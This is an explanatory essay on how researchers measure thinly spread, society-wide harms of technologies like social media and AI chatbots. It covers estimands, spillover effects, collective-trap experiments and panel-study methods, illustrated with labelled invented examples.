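# Measuring the society-wide harms of a technology already in wide use: what the social media disputes teach about AI

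## Why a thinly spread harm is hard to see

A diffuse harm is too small or too indirect to see in any one person but adds up across a population. For about a decade, researchers have argued over whether social media causes such harm, mainly to adolescents' mental health and to politics. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the chatbots and assistants that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the argument is about method. Researchers who accept the same figures still disagree about what caused them, partly because nobody can identify the individual victims and partly because almost everyone was already using the product by the time anyone looked for harm.

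### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology raises everyone's score on a distress questionnaire by 0.05 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much scores ordinarily vary between people, so the increase is one-twentieth of that typical variation. Someone exactly in the middle of the population would move up to about the 52nd percentile of the original scores and would not feel the change.

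Suppose clinicians treat the top 5.0% of scores as a sign of probable illness. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.645 SD above the average. After everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD, the cut-off is only 1.595 SD above the new average, and about 5.5% of people score above it. That is roughly one extra case per 185 people. A doctor with 2,000 patients would expect 100 cases before the shift and about 111 after it, but chance alone makes such a count vary by about ten, so she would have no reason to notice the increase. Among a billion users, the same shift produces about 5.4 million extra cases.

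This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If a tenth of users moved by 0.5 SD and the rest did not move, the average effect would still be 0.05 SD, but there would be about 7.6 million extra cases. The average alone therefore does not determine how many people are harmed.

To say that the technology caused those cases, researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe that, so they use a stand-in, usually a group of similar people who lack the technology. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the usual level of statistical significance, a simple trial needs about 6,300 people in each group.

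Near-universal adoption takes the stand-in away. By 2022 about 95% of under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had used social media in the past month. The few who abstain are an odd group to compare anyone with. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, an annual volume of wellbeing research, include an analysis of 15-year-olds in 47 countries in which non-users were more likely than light users to report very high life satisfaction and also more likely to report very low. Abstainers also live in the society that everyone else's use has changed. A teenager without an account still has friends who have stopped meeting in person. (What happens to one person who quits and what happens when everybody does are different quantities, and the next section separates them.)

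### Why a national trend cannot settle the cause

The social media dispute began with a worsening of adolescent mental health in several English-speaking countries from the early 2010s. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, an early statement of the argument, collected the American figures. The share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 13.1% in 2005 to 19.9% in 2017, and hospital admissions for self-harm tripled among girls aged 10 to 14. Most of the increases began in the early 2010s, as teenagers were getting social media on their phones, and most were larger among girls. Young people also rated their lives lower. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average rating among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and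 New Zealand fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025.

The timing fits, which is a reasonable ground for suspecting social media, but it is much weaker as proof, partly because the trend depends on which years and which outcome are chosen. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks high school students every two years whether they have felt persistently sad or hopeless. Langreo (2024) reported in Education Week that 42% said yes in 2021 and 40% in 2023, up from 30% a decade earlier. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), which adds the 2025 survey, shows that the share fell over two years but rose over ten. Over the same ten years, the share of students who reported an injury from a suicide attempt fell.

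According to RAND's *Adolescent Depression Trend Reversed as Share Receiving Treatment Increased* (2026), the rate of major depressive episodes among American adolescents fell by more than 25% from 2021 to 2024, in every age group and both sexes. In *New CDC Data Shows Remarkable Improvements in Youth Mental Health* (2026), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of the case against screens, points out that similar CDC figures improved while screen use stayed at historic highs. This is evidence against the view that social media explains nearly all of the trend. But it again relies on comparing two trends over time, this time to argue against harm. 2021 was a pandemic year, and the end of the pandemic could easily have outweighed a smaller harm from social media that never went away.

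Medical practice changed too. Counts of emergency visits are among the most alarming figures in the debate, and Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us*, went through the rules that produce them. In almost every year from 2007 to 2016 they found a change that could have moved the count:

- In 2011 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that doctors screen women and girls over 12 for depression every year, and from 2012 insurers had to cover the cost.
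- In 2013 psychiatrists adopted a new diagnostic manual with a wider definition of depression.
- In October 2015 hospitals moved to a new code book, which forced staff to state whether an injury was self-inflicted. Under the old one they could leave the cause open.
- In October 2016 new guidance told hospitals to record suicidal thoughts in addition to another psychiatric diagnosis, a combination that the old rules had barred from insurance claims.

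From 2006 to 2021, visits with a code for suicidal thoughts rose 459%, while deaths by suicide rose 66%. Choi and colleagues conclude that reported suicidal behaviours rose 233% and that the true rise in mental disorders was below 30% to 50%. *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes*, which covers every hospital visit in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019, finds the same two increases, one in 2012 after the screening advice and a sharper one in 2016–2017 after the coding change.

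This complicates the trend argument, because a screening rule for girls introduced in 2011 would produce a jump in the figures for girls around the time smartphones spread. But the rule doesn't explain all of the deterioration. A 66% rise in suicides is hard to attribute to screening, and billing rules don't affect the questionnaire that students fill in for the CDC. Survey data has its own problem, though, since RAND warns that changes in the federal survey's methods limit comparison with years before 2021. The rise in depression was measured before those changes and the recent fall after them.

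A single national trend allows only one comparison of before and after, so any other possible cause that changed at the same time fits it about equally well. Critics of the social media explanation name housing costs, insecure work and student debt, usually without showing that any of these explains the trend better.

Comparing countries should help, since their histories differ. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues compared under-25s in 2006–2011 with under-25s in 2020–2025. Life ratings fell by 0.81 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, by 0.42 in the United Kingdom and Ireland and by 0.31 in Western Europe. In Latin America they rose by 0.26. In 2022, at least 90% of young people in each of these groups had used social media in the past month. If adoption alone lowered life ratings, they should have fallen in Latin America too. The harm may well depend on what people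 do on the platforms or on what else is going on in their lives. But then a fall in life ratings as social media spread is not enough to show harm, and anyone arguing for it also has to explain why the same apps would hurt teenagers in Ohio and not in Mexico.

### Haidt and Rausch's two questions

Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and his collaborator Zach Rausch make the fullest recent case against social media in a chapter of the same World Happiness Report. The chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), separates two questions that public argument tends to treat as one.

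Their "product safety question" is whether social media is safe for adolescents, meaning that ordinary use does not substantially raise their risk of mental illness or regularly expose them to serious direct harms, such as sextortion and cyberbullying. They answer no. Their "historical trends question" is whether the spread of always-available social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness that followed. They answer yes, but concede that this question is harder and that studies run today cannot on their own settle what caused a change that began over a decade ago.

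As evidence on product safety, they present surveys of young people, testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians, internal company documents and four kinds of academic study. They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, "more likely than not". They reason that making children wait until 16, the age limit Australia adopted in December 2025, would do little harm, whereas wrongly clearing the product could do a great deal. They say they are acting as prosecutors.

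Haidt and Rausch then use scale to address the historical question. They estimate that more than ten million of the roughly 39 million American adolescents who use social media suffer some direct harm each year. For depression, they use the same arithmetic as the invented example. Trials in which people cut down on social media show an average gain in wellbeing of about 0.22 standard deviations (SD). On a common wellbeing questionnaire, the average score is near 51, the SD is near 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41, and raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD lowers that share to about 5.0%. Haidt and Rausch therefore estimate that two weeks of reduced use by young adults would cut the prevalence of depression by about a third, and that a return to normal use would raise it by half.

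The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the estimated effect of 0.22 SD. That estimate comes from 32 trials with 5,544 participants in total, fewer than a single trial would need in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* lists what else has to hold. (The post is by a wellbeing researcher who had Anthropic's model Claude write the critique, with his own textbook as background.) The gain must last beyond a few weeks, the results from college students must apply to younger adolescents, and none of the gain can come from participants who knew what the trial was about and expected to feel better. The participants' friends also stayed online. Haidt and Rausch think this supports their case, because teenagers lose touch with friends if they quit alone but not if their whole school quits together. They may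 be right, in which case the society-wide effect would be larger than the trials suggest, but nobody has measured it. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, social media's historical contribution would be much smaller.

Replication Index also objects to the step from "harms millions" to "caused the trend", arguing that alcohol harms people on a vast scale too, yet drinking has not changed enough to explain any recent trend in young people's mental health. The comparison is a bit unfair, since social media use went from rare to constant within a few years and drinking had no comparable jump. Harm at scale combined with a jump in exposure makes it more likely that social media caused the trend, but how much more likely depends on the size of the effect, which is disputed.

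Haidt and Rausch argue that studies finding little or no link blend unlike things together, and that the link grows when the analysis is limited to girls, social media, and anxiety and depression. In one large review, the correlation is 0.01 for general wellbeing, 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Narrowing the analysis this way is legitimate if the hypothesis was about depressed girls from the start, but it is also a reliable way to find a bigger number in noisy data. Readers can tell which happened only if the analysis plan was fixed in advance. Professional bodies also disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent official reports on the subject and found that they drew on similar kinds of research but shared under 1% of their sources and reached different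 conclusions.

The most serious reply to the "yes" comes from the international chapter of the same volume. Across 47 countries, Helliwell and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the average hours 15-year-olds spend on social media and how young people's life ratings compare with those of older adults. Among those countries, the English-speaking ones rank in the middle for hours and at the bottom for young people's happiness. A sense of belonging at school was associated with far larger differences in life satisfaction than social media use was, about four times larger even for girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland. These are also correlations, and unhappiness may make students feel they don't belong. The volume's editors hold that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries but does not fully explain the decline anywhere.

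### The same problem with AI, faster

Some harms from AI have an identifiable victim, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. Others are spread thinly across many people. A person who talks to a chatbot in the evening instead of ringing a friend may end up slightly lonelier, and so may the friend, even one who has never used a chatbot. Someone who relies on an assistant for writing or diagnosis may lose skill so gradually that the loss shows only when the assistant is missing, and if a whole year group declines together, marking on a curve hides it. Convincing fakes can lower trust in genuine photographs among people who have never made a fake. A graduate cannot know about an entry-level job that a firm decided not to advertise. A slight push on everyone's political feelings, or a slight widening of the gap between the parties, would be invisible in any one voter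 but could still matter in an election. Whether AI does any of this is still an open question, and later sections discuss the evidence.

Researchers have fewer comparison groups for AI than they had for social media. Facebook opened college by college between 2004 and 2006, and fast internet reached some regions years before others, so for a while researchers could compare places that had them with similar places that did not. ChatGPT opened to most of the world on a single day. Assistants then appeared inside search engines, word processors and phones that people already owned, which makes it hard to say who counts as a non-user.

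The surveys were also badly timed to detect harm from chatbots. CDC questioned students in 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released in between, so the last survey before its release took place during the worst of the pandemic. Measured from that baseline, adolescent depression in the United States fell by more than a quarter as chatbots spread, though hardly anyone would credit chatbots with the decline. RAND published its 2024 figures in December 2026, after newer systems had replaced the ones teenagers were using in 2024.

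## The effect on one person and the effect on a society

Haidt and Rausch estimated how much depression social media causes by taking the gain measured in trials where people cut down while their friends carry on, and applying it to a whole population. Critics of the social media explanation use the same trials to argue that, because people who quit feel only slightly better, social media can't have caused most of a large decline in teenage mental health. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), Chris Felton, a postdoctoral fellow at Baylor University and one of Choi's co-authors on emergency visits, replies that this doesn't follow. He argues that the trials and the "social media hypothesis" (his name for the claim that mass adoption drove much of the decline) concern different estimands. An estimand is the quantity that researchers want to estimate,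 including for whom, for how long and compared with what, so we can learn little about one estimand from a small value for another.

### Joining, quitting and the passage of years

The hypothesis is about teenagers who join social media, whereas most trials study people who quit after years of use. Quitting may not undo what joining did. Felton imagines a girl, Alice, who started young and got into the habit of comparing herself with classmates and influencers. Three weeks offline may barely weaken the habit, so a trial of quitting would show a small effect even if social media had created it. Better recruiting can't solve this, because only current users can quit, and they can no longer join for the first time. The participants are also mostly adults, and many trials ask them only to cut down or to drop a single platform.

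Trials also typically last only one to three weeks, while the hypothesis concerns years of use. To test it, researchers would want to compare a 16-year-old who stayed off social media until 14 and then used it for two years with a 16-year-old who never used it. A typical trial instead compares two people who have both used it for two years, one of whom then stops for three weeks, so their pasts are almost identical. Felton doesn't assume that longer trials would show larger gains, because the benefit of quitting might build up over three years or fade as people get used to their new routine.

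The same two problems apply to AI. A student who has written every essay with an assistant since she was 12 has missed years of practice, and three weeks without the assistant won't make up for that.

Felton puts most weight on scale. A typical trial takes one person offline and leaves everyone around her online. It therefore measures the individual effect, meaning what changes for one person who starts or stops while everyone else carries on. The hypothesis concerns the society-wide effect, which is what changes when nearly everyone adopts or gives up the technology together. (Felton calls these the "local-intervention" and "global-intervention" effects.)

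### The two averages

Suppose a population has $n$ people, numbered $i = 1, 2, \ldots, n$. Let $Y_i$ be person $i$'s distress score, and let $Z_i$ be 1 if researchers encourage her to quit and 0 if they don't. The textbook effect of the encouragement on her is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, her score if they encourage her minus her score if they don't.

This notation takes for granted that her score depends only on what she does herself. If Alice's mood also depends on whether her friend Bill is online, $Y_i(1)$ has no single value, because Alice offline with Bill online is in a different situation from Alice offline with Bill offline. So Felton makes each score depend on everybody's assignments. In a simplified version of his notation, $Y_i(a, \mathbf{b})$ is person $i$'s distress when her own assignment is $a$ and the list of everyone else's is $\mathbf{b}$. A bold $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros,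 meaning that researchers encourage none of the others, and a bold $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, meaning that they encourage all of them. The average individual effect is then

$$\tau_{\text{individual}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1, \mathbf{0}) - Y_i(0, \mathbf{0})\right]$$

In words, take each person's distress if researchers encourage her and nobody else to quit, subtract her distress if they encourage nobody, and average the result over the population. The average society-wide effect is

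$$\tau_{\text{society}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1, \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0, \mathbf{0})\right]$$

which is each person's distress if researchers encourage everybody to quit, minus her distress if they encourage nobody, again averaged. Both formulas subtract the same thing, the world as it is now. They differ only in what happens to a quitter when everyone else quits too.

The two averages are equal if there is no spillover, meaning that one person's use has no effect on anybody else. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption, and Felton separates two versions of it. In the weaker version, the participants in a trial don't affect one another. A trial of 80 Instagram users who answered an advert probably meets that condition, since few of them will know each other, and it can give a sound estimate of the individual effect. Researchers need the stronger version, in which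 nobody in the population affects anybody else, to read the same figure as the society-wide effect. The stronger version fails if friends outside the trial affect the participants.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a product raises each user's distress by 0.05 SD, and also raises the distress of users and non-users alike by 0.20 SD times the share of their peers who use it. If 90% use it, the peer effect is 0.18 SD, so a user has 0.23 SD of extra distress and a non-user has 0.18 SD.

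For a user who quits alone, the harm falls from 0.23 to 0.18 SD, a gain of 0.05 SD. If everybody quits, the harm from a person's own use and the harm from other people's use both disappear. The nine people in ten who were users gain 0.23 SD, the one who was not gains 0.18 SD, and the average gain is 0.225 SD. Even a perfectly run trial of individual quitting would therefore measure less than a quarter of the society-wide effect.

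Recruiting more people doesn't reveal the peer term. If half the users in one school quit, the share of students who are users falls to 45% and the peer term falls to 0.09 SD. The quitters are at 0.09 and the remaining users at 0.14, so the difference is still 0.05, because both groups have the same classmates. The peer term shows up only in a comparison with another school where nobody quit. Users there are still at 0.23, which is 0.09 SD worse than the remaining users in the first school. For this reason, Felton recommends cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups such as schools. He also mentions two-stage designs, in which researchers randomise the schools first and then the students inside them.

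The peer term could also be a benefit. For example, users of a neighbourhood app might find it tiring but pass on useful news to everyone on the street. If other people's use lowers distress by 0.05 SD times the share who use the app, the peer benefit at 90% use is 0.045 SD. Users end up 0.005 SD worse off than in a world without the app and abstainers 0.045 SD better off, so the average effect across everyone is zero. Every trial of quitting would still show a gain of 0.05 SD.

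| Effect of peers' use on everyone's distress | Gain to one user who quits | Average gain if everyone quits |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.20 SD × share | 0.05 SD | 0.225 SD |
| None | 0.05 SD | 0.045 SD |
| Lowers it by 0.05 SD × share | 0.05 SD | 0 |
| Lowers it by 0.10 SD × share | 0.05 SD | −0.045 SD (a loss) |

The middle column never changes, so no number of trials of this kind could tell the rows apart.

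### How other people's use reaches someone who abstains

Felton describes four routes. Economists have tested one of them, exclusion, for AI as well as for social media. The AI parallels to the other three are conjectures.

**Shared content.** After Alice deletes the apps, her friends still show her posts on their phones, so she keeps comparing herself with other people. Someone who never opens a chatbot can also receive its mistakes, for instance when a relative forwards a confident wrong answer about a medicine to the family group chat.

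A technology may affect a person's mood through the people around them. If social media makes Alice's friends anxious, she may catch some of their anxiety, perhaps through long conversations about their problems. If heavy chatbot use made people more withdrawn, the people they live with would be affected too.

When friends do most of their socialising online, a teenager who leaves social media misses it and has fewer chances to meet them in person. In 2026 the British government had 13-to-17-year-olds in 309 households try a month of restrictions. The teenagers reported better sleep and concentration, but many felt disconnected from their friends, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. The study relied on self-reports and cannot establish cause, according to the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026). This exclusion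 can make quitting look harmful in a trial, since quitting alone may hurt even where everyone would gain from quitting together. Similarly, a student who writes her own essays may slip down the class ranking as her classmates use AI to improve theirs.

**Institutions that adapt.** If bad news spreads better on social media, newspapers may print more of it, and Alice will read it in the paper after she quits social media. Some adaptation helps, as when public pressure leads companies to remove harmful posts. With AI, an employer who receives thousands of machine-written applications might stop reading cover letters, even those that applicants wrote themselves. A news site that loses readers to AI summaries might close its local desk, and people who have never used a chatbot would lose their local news. This route will be the hardest to test, because newspapers and employers respond to what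 the whole country does and won't change when one school goes offline.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the monetary cost of exclusion. They surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student considered giving up the app for four weeks in three situations. In the first, the student quits alone. In the second, the researchers have also offered money to every other participating student at the same university to quit. In the third, the student and all the other participants at the university quit together.

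To get honest answers, the researchers gave the choices real consequences. For the first two situations, a computer would draw a sum of money, and a student selected for the study would receive it for quitting only if she had said she would accept less. Overstating her price could therefore lose her a deal she wanted. For the third, students first chose, with no money involved, whether to turn everyone's accounts off or leave them on. Those who chose "off" then decided how much money they would turn down to have the accounts turned off.

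| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | ask for $55 | ask for $47 |
| Quitting after the researchers have asked the others to quit | ask for $39 | ask for $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for the whole group to stop using the app. The researchers call this a trap, in which people use a product because others do, while wishing that nobody had it. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports why people stay on an app they would like to see gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users.

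The figures also put a rough dollar value on spillover. If a TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, then being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than nobody having it. For Instagram the gap is $53. Students who didn't use the apps, and so were already excluded, would pay an average of $65 for the others to stop using TikTok and $39 for them to stop using Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

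These are prices for a situation that none of the students had experienced. The researchers had told them that the campus-wide shutdown would go ahead if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and no university reached that threshold. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the people most attached to the apps probably stayed away. The results also differed depending on how the question was asked. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than would pay for their campus to be without it. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, more than the 46% who would pay for their campus to be without it.

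The gap between quitting alone and quitting together seems more reliable than any single dollar figure. The researchers reran the comparison assuming that everyone willing to quit alone for nothing actually valued the app at minus $210, and the average payment needed to quit alone stayed positive, at $38 and $19. When they put the same questions to users of map apps, people valued having the apps around, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. Still, the experiment measured what students would pay, and a student might pay a lot to stop feeling left out and be no less depressed a month later.

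Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on AI, reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Each extra ten percentage points raised the amount parents would pay by $1.83, so going from 20% to 80% raised it by about $11, or more than 60%.

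The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a trial in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57% of them preferred a world in which no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription as the other parents were. This is good evidence that parents feel pressure to keep up. The experiment didn't address whether teenagers without AI fall behind.

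### How far the argument goes

Felton removes an objection to the social media hypothesis but adds no evidence for it, as he makes clear. He doesn't fully endorse the hypothesis and thinks economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too. In the invented example, the peer effect of 0.20 SD was an assumption, and a trial result of 0.05 SD fits every row of the first table, including the one where things get worse when everyone quits. Anyone who uses the argument to explain away small trial results needs separate evidence for the peer effect.

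The peer effect would also have to be large. Felton compares a person who quits social media alone with a smoker who quits in a cramped building full of smokers. The comparison illustrates the direction of the bias but fits its size poorly, because second-hand smoke does much less damage than smoking. To get from 0.05 SD to 0.225 SD, other people's use has to harm a user more than three times as much as her own does. That is a strong claim, but not an absurd one, since the main harm of social media might be that friends stop meeting, and lasting effects of joining young could explain part of the gap instead.

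If peers' use does most of the harm, distress should have risen almost as much among teenagers without accounts as among users (0.18 SD against 0.23 SD in the example), although abstainers are an unusual group. Wellbeing should also have fallen in places where nearly everyone uses social media. Helliwell and colleagues reported that young people's life ratings rose in Latin America, which counts against a large peer effect that is the same everywhere. Other survey evidence points the opposite way. The World Happiness Report's *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (2026) finds that internet use is associated with higher wellbeing among people whose demographic peers make little use of social media, and with lower wellbeing as peers use it more. That is a correlation, and groups with high use differ in many other ways, especially age.

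If scale matters, people should also gain more when they quit social media in groups. The polling firm SMRC and Princeton University tested this in Indonesia with 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals. They asked some to quit for a month alone, some to quit together with willing members of their household, and the rest to carry on. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports that, compared with those who carried on, overall wellbeing on a 100-point scale improved by 0.8 points among people who quit alone and 1.6 points among people who quit with their household. Felton predicts this pattern and cites the experiment as suggestive evidence. But depression improved more among those who quit alone (2.1 points against 1.4), and SMRC reports no direct test of one group against the other. Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied, so the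 trial may understate the benefit of quitting together. A household is also a small part of anyone's social world, and the people whose absence online would matter most to a teenager are at school.

Even a good estimate of the society-wide effect wouldn't settle how much of the decline since 2012 social media caused. Researchers would have to work back from the decline to its causes, with several acting at once and each building up over years. Felton knows of no formal method for doing this with a trend across a population. He thinks it is best to combine kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses, as epidemiologists did for cigarettes and lung cancer.

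Surveys have the same problem of scale. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have used Monitoring the Future, a large survey of American students. It records how much students use social media now but not when they started, and the data don't identify their schools, so researchers can't tell which students are surrounded by heavy users. Felton concludes that even if every other problem were solved, such data could at best give an average of individual effects across people with an unknown mix of histories of use.

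## Surveys and panel studies

Felton thinks surveys can give at most the average individual effect. Even that is hard to estimate, because people choose how much time they spend online, and their reasons may also affect how they feel. Most research on social media and wellbeing still compares people who chose to spend different amounts of time online. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review that pooled 226 such correlational studies.

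### Thousands of analyses of one survey

A one-time survey can show that heavier social media users are unhappier, but not why. Social media may have made them unhappy, they may have used it more because they were unhappy, or something else, such as neglectful parents, may have caused both. Haidt and Rausch accept this limitation.

The size of the link also depends on choices that careful researchers could make differently. If a questionnaire has ten questions about mood, averaging any selection of them gives a measure of wellbeing, so there are 1,023 possible measures. With four ways to measure technology use and the choice of whether to adjust for family background, there are 8,184 possible analyses, and someone who wants a particular answer can often find an analysis that gives it.

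In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and the United Kingdom. They used specification-curve analysis, which means running many analyses instead of choosing one. They estimated the link between digital technology use and wellbeing for each defensible combination of wellbeing measure, technology measure and control variables, then ranked the thousands of estimates from most negative to most positive and examined their median and spread. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did. People were still making this comparison in 2026, for example in Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

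In a 2020 reply, the psychologist Jean Twenge, Haidt and co-authors objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with other screen use, and girls with boys. This was an early version of Haidt and Rausch's complaint about blending. They also objected that the analysis adjusted for things that heavy use might itself change, such as how well a teenager gets on with their parents.

School data from Greater Manchester show how much the first two choices matter. In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), the first-year correlation between pupils' hours on social media and their internalising symptoms, meaning worry and low mood, was 0.24 among girls and 0.10 among boys. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in symptoms that social media use explained, 5.7% for girls and 1.0% for boys. For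 gaming, the correlation was 0.05 among girls and −0.07 among boys, so an analysis that pooled girls and boys would find almost nothing. Opposite associations for different social media activities can also cancel out. In *Does gender matter?*, chatting and self-presentation were associated with more symptoms and online sociability with fewer. That study also found that the link grew stronger at higher levels of use, which a straight-line analysis would understate.

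The argument over control variables is harder to settle. If a bad relationship with parents drives teenagers online and also makes them unhappy, researchers should adjust for it. But if heavy use causes the bad relationship, adjusting for it removes part of the harm they are trying to measure. A single survey can't show which came first, and the specification curve includes both kinds of analysis without establishing which is right. The curve is useful for showing how much an answer depends on analysts' choices, but its middle value depends on which analyses are included, and running thousands of them doesn't remove a flaw they all share.

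The same dispute arose again in 2025 over later work by Przybylski and Matti Vuorre. Critics accused them of "blending" years, ages, countries and technologies, and so understating any harm to young girls. In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre reply, correctly, that they estimated separate associations for each country and analysed each technology indicator separately. They also say that they never studied teenage girls' use of social media, and in one of their datasets the youngest age group, as defined by Facebook, ran from 13 to 34. Their averages may therefore be sound but provide little information about 13-year-old girls.

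### Why explaining 0.4% of the variation can go with a large harm

The share of variation a product explains does not measure how much harm it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population uses a product that doubles the risk of an illness from 1% to 2%. The product causes a third of all cases, but in a survey of that population its use would explain only about 0.17% of the variation in who is ill, less than half of Orben and Przybylski's figure. Nearly all the variation comes from other factors that determine which users and non-users become ill.

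The share of variation in distress that use explains also depends on how much use differs between people. If everyone used a product equally and it raised everyone's distress by 0.05 SD, use would explain none of the variation. As a technology approaches universal adoption, this share can fall while the total harm rises.

The 0.4% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which could arise entirely because unhappy teenagers go online more, so it isn't evidence of a large harm.

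### Following the same people

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can at least show what came first. The standard analysis is the cross-lagged panel model. Let $S_{i,t}$ be the time that person $i$ spends on social media in survey wave $t$, and $D_{i,t}$ her distress, both measured from the sample average. The model has two equations:

$$D_{i,t+1} = a\,D_{i,t} + b\,S_{i,t} + e_{i,t+1}$$

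$$S_{i,t+1} = c\,S_{i,t} + d\,D_{i,t} + u_{i,t+1}$$

The first equation predicts next year's distress from this year's distress and this year's use. The second predicts next year's use from the same two measures, and $e$ and $u$ are the prediction errors. If $b$ is positive, people who use social media more this year are more distressed next year than their current distress alone would predict. If $d$ is positive, more distress this year predicts more use next year, given current use. The model gets its name from its diagram, where the lines from use to distress and from distress to use cross.

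Lasting differences between people can make $b$ and $d$ positive even when neither use nor distress affects the other. Suppose that half the variation in each is permanent and half is random from year to year, and that the permanent parts have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because difficult homes produce both heavy use and distress. Then $b$ and $d$ both equal 0.13. A girl's distress score this year is only a rough guide to how distressed she usually is. Her hours online help to predict next year's score because they add information about her home, and therefore about her usual distress. A researcher would report that social media use and distress increase each other. Cheng and colleagues would class both effects as large, because 0.12 counts as large in such models.

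The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by first splitting each score into three parts:

$$D_{i,t} = m_t + A_i + D^{*}_{i,t} \qquad\qquad S_{i,t} = n_t + B_i + S^{*}_{i,t}$$

Here $m_t$ and $n_t$ are everyone's averages in wave $t$, $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the person's lasting distance from those averages (the "random intercepts"), and the starred terms are the person's departure from their own usual level in that wave. Researchers then fit the two cross-lagged equations to the starred terms alone, which requires at least three waves. The estimate now describes whether a girl who spends more time online than is usual for her is more distressed than is usual for her in the next wave. In the invented example it would correctly be zero.

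The correction also removes some of the effects that a study of diffuse harm is meant to detect. If use rises across a whole year group and everyone becomes slightly more distressed, both increases go into the averages $m_t$ and $n_t$. If a girl joined social media at ten and has been sadder ever since, her sadness goes into $A_i$ as though it were part of her character. The remaining estimate covers only the effect of ups and downs in use among people who already have their habits.

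### The Manchester panel

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known recent study of this kind in December 2025, and it made headlines the next month. They used data from #BeeWell, a programme that surveyed pupils in Greater Manchester in the autumns of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The study included 25,629 pupils who answered at least once, aged about twelve and a half on average at the start. Pupils reported their weekday hours on social media, in steps from none to seven or more, and answered ten questions about worry and other emotional difficulties.

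Heavier users were more distressed. Lasting levels of use and symptoms had a correlation of 0.27 among girls and 0.12 among boys. But when a girl used social media more than usual one autumn, her symptoms were no higher than usual the next autumn. The estimated effect, in standardised units, was −0.006 for girls, and for boys it was −0.034 over the first year and −0.001 over the second. None of these figures differs reliably from zero. Symptoms didn't predict later social media use either. Splitting use into active (chatting and posting) and passive (scrolling) made no difference.

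The estimate for girls is also fairly precise. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, an extra hour a day raises symptoms a year later by about 0.014 SD. At that rate, a girl would have to add about three and a half hours a day to reach the 0.05 SD in the first invented example.

The researchers followed a rule of thumb, from Ferguson and a colleague, that effect sizes below 0.10 are probably not meaningful, because largely unrelated variables often correlate at about that level in large studies. The rule made no difference here, since the estimates were close to zero. It is a poor rule for diffuse harms, though, because researchers who followed it would dismiss a harm of 0.05 SD no matter how many people it affected.

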